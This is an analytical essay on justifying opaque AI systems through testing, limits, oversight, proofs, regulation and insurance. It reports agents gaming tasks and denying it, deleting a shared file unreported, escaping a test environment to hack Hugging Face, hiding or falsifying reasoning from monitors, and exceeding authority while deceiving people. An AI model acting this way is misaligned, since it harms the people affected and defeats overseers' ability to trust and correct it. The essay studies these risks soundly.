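- *Reports of side effects.* Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents have reported in public posts. Nobody has verified them or knows how many tasks went well, so they can't give a rate. Reports of suspected drug reactions have the same weakness, but a regulator can order the manufacturer to investigate.

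The comparison is weakest on licensing. Patients can accept a drug that nobody understands partly because someone other than its maker has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Whether people are easier to inspect

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. The reasons a judge gives for refusing bail don't describe what happened in her brain, and people often mistake their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think the explanation should give the kind of reasons people expect from officials and need not describe how the model works internally. Regulators who demand more may keep good systems out of the fields that would benefit most.

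Some psychological research supports this. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that the concern is that AI is opaque in a different way from people, not that it is more opaque. People have a lifetime of practice in guessing how another person might go wrong, and that practice helps much less with a language model. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situation.

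Giving reasons also makes a decision-maker accountable. If a judge refuses bail because a defendant has no fixed address, lawyers can hold her to that reason in the next case, and a higher court can overrule her if the reason is bad. But a model's stated reason may have no connection with its next answer, and one model may rank millions of people, far more than one judge could hear.

On the other hand, a model is much easier to test than a judge. An auditor can give it 10,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether the name changes the ranking. No recruiter could read that many without getting tired or noticing the pattern. So it seems reasonable to hold machines to a stricter standard than people, but mostly by testing them more. Demanding a complete account of a model's inner workings would rule out nearly every large model, and nobody can give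 such an account of a person either.

### What measured behaviour can show

The most direct substitute for looking inside a model is to measure what it does. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0 percent for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

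These figures are useful to a buyer. An office that gives an agent 1,000 similar tasks a day could expect about eight cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. But the 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what agents do.

Testers can also miss cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute used another AI system to review the record of each run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. The American standards institute NIST had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but says its detection tool could have missed others.

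A rate also doesn't measure how bad each case is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. Eight cheats a day might all be skipped checks on a spreadsheet, or one might delete a customer database.

### Limits, delays and the power to stop

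An operator can also limit the damage without knowing how often the model will fail. If a bank's software refuses payments above £500 a day, an agent can't spend more even if it tries. Such a limit works best when ordinary software enforces it, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. But the surrounding software can have faults too. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment.

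Operators can make actions reversible by moving deleted files to a recycling bin, holding payments for a day or saving emails as drafts. Such a safeguard would have helped the team that lost its file in Gray Swan's scenario. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of the incidents in Reward Hacking in the Wild as causing either no real damage or a loss that people could recover from. It rated another 17 percent as hard to recover from and 3.4 percent as irreversible or critical. People chose which incidents to post, so these shares may not hold for agents in general. They still suggest that operators should concentrate on the few actions that nobody can undo.

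A person with authority to stop the system is an effective safeguard only if they notice the problem in time. A recruiter who must approve 600 AI-ranked applications in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. An AI agent can send a payment faster than a person can read about it. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* advises against black-box systems that act on their own in medicine, but not against all unexplainable medical AI. That distinction makes sense only if the doctor has enough time and information to disagree with the system.

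Good records make stopping more effective. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived people about it. No agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is encouraging, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on such a list.

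People affected by a decision can find errors that the system's operator never sees, if they have a right to appeal. An appeal doesn't require anyone to understand the model, because a recruiter can reread the rejected application without seeing the model's ranking. Sending the appeal back to the same model would achieve much less. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and where it allows them, the person can usually demand human review. But applicants can only use this right if they know that a system rejected them, and an employer can argue that the decision wasn't fully automated even if a person only clicked "approve".

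### Proofs of the code a model writes

When a model writes software, people can sometimes verify the result without trusting the model. A developer specifies a requirement, such as that the program must never approve a payment above £500. The model writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets this requirement for every possible input. A *proof checker*, a small program, then accepts the proof only if each logical step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

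In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, the proof provides the confirmation that Boiten thought current AI could never offer.

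The proof, however, covers the library and not Claude, which could still write a faulty program the next day. It also guarantees only what the specification states. A payment program that never pays more than £500 can still pay £400 to the wrong person, unless the specification rules that out too.

Proofs also fit well with Rudin's approach. A company could have a model write an ordinary program to make thousands of decisions, instead of having the model make them itself. The company could then read, test and partly verify the program, and if it made an error, someone could repair the line of code responsible.

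### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to understand their models completely. For high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications, it relies mostly on substitutes for that understanding. The supplier must design the system so that people can interrupt it and disregard or reverse its outputs. Organisations that use it must follow the instructions and, as Singhal notes, give oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, so a manager who makes someone responsible in name only would be breaking the law.

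If a supplier has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A supplier that can't find or repair a fault can therefore still comply by switching the system off. Suppliers must also monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents. The Act is less strict before a sale. Unlike drug makers, who need a licence, suppliers of most high-risk systems, including recruitment software, assess their own compliance.

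These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover. Separate rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but these will do little to help an individual applicant who is rejected.

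### Risks that insurers cannot assess

An insurer can cover a risk without understanding its cause, as long as past losses are a good guide to future ones. Language models have a short loss record, and they keep changing. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. Another insurer, Mosaic, declined to cover language models because it considered them too much of a black box.

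Some insurers have tried to cover AI models based on measured performance, which doesn't require looking inside them. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover through a start-up called Armilla, which tests a model before insuring it. The policy can pay out if the model's performance later falls well below that first result.

Shared flaws are a harder problem for insurers. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing £100,000 through an AI error. Their expected losses total £10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely exceed £13 million, and an insurer can plan for that. If all the firms use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer and leave the firms without compensation. A law requiring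 firms to carry insurance would therefore work only if insurers could limit how many of their customers depended on the same model.

### The dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

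Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future models for internal use. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. The sources are mostly anonymous, and Mills gives no figures for how many employees hold each view, so it is hard to tell how widespread the alarm is.

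Anthropic is right about the risk of internal use. The Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased model, so a model can harm people who have never had access to it. Keeping models internal would prevent misuse by customers, but it would also keep those models out of public tests such as Gray Swan's. Only the company would then be measuring the risk, unless it gave outside testers access.

### Three uses compared

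How much inspection a system needs depends on what happens when it makes a mistake. A language model may have the same weights in all three of these uses, but its errors have very different consequences:

| | Drafting text | Ranking job applicants | Acting unsupervised with payment access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone notice the error? | Usually, if the user knows the subject and reads the draft | Rarely in one case, more easily in tests on many applicants | Often only after the payment |
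| Can someone undo it? | Yes, until the user sends or publishes the text | Only while the job is still open | Sometimes, if the bank or seller cooperates |
| Can money make up for it? | There is usually no loss before publication | Only roughly, since nobody knows who would have got the job | Mostly, if the victim can find someone able to pay |

Drafting is the easiest use of such a system to justify. A person who knows the subject can correct a false sentence before anyone else sees it, so nobody needs to know why the model wrote it. This safeguard fails if the user doesn't check the draft or knows too little to judge it. AI search summaries lack the safeguard because the company publishes them before anyone has read them.

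Using a model to rank job applicants can be harder to justify than letting an AI agent spend small amounts of money. A wrongly rejected applicant may never suspect an error, and the employer learns only about the people it interviews. The employer could check for missed candidates by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the model ranked low. If 12 out of 100 turn out to be as good as those at the top, the model is ranking many good applicants too low. The employer would also need to offer real appeals and compare the model with a readable points system. If the points system does as well, there is little reason to use the model.

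The owner of an agent that can make payments can at least calculate the largest direct loss. If the agent has a limit of £500 a day and the owner checks the account weekly, that loss is £3,500, however badly the model behaves. If a malicious website tricks the same agent for 10,000 customers in the same week, the total could reach £35 million, so the company that supplies the agent needs a way to stop all of them at once. A spending limit also doesn't prevent harm that doesn't involve money. For example, the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh on a blog while its operator wasn't checking the posts.
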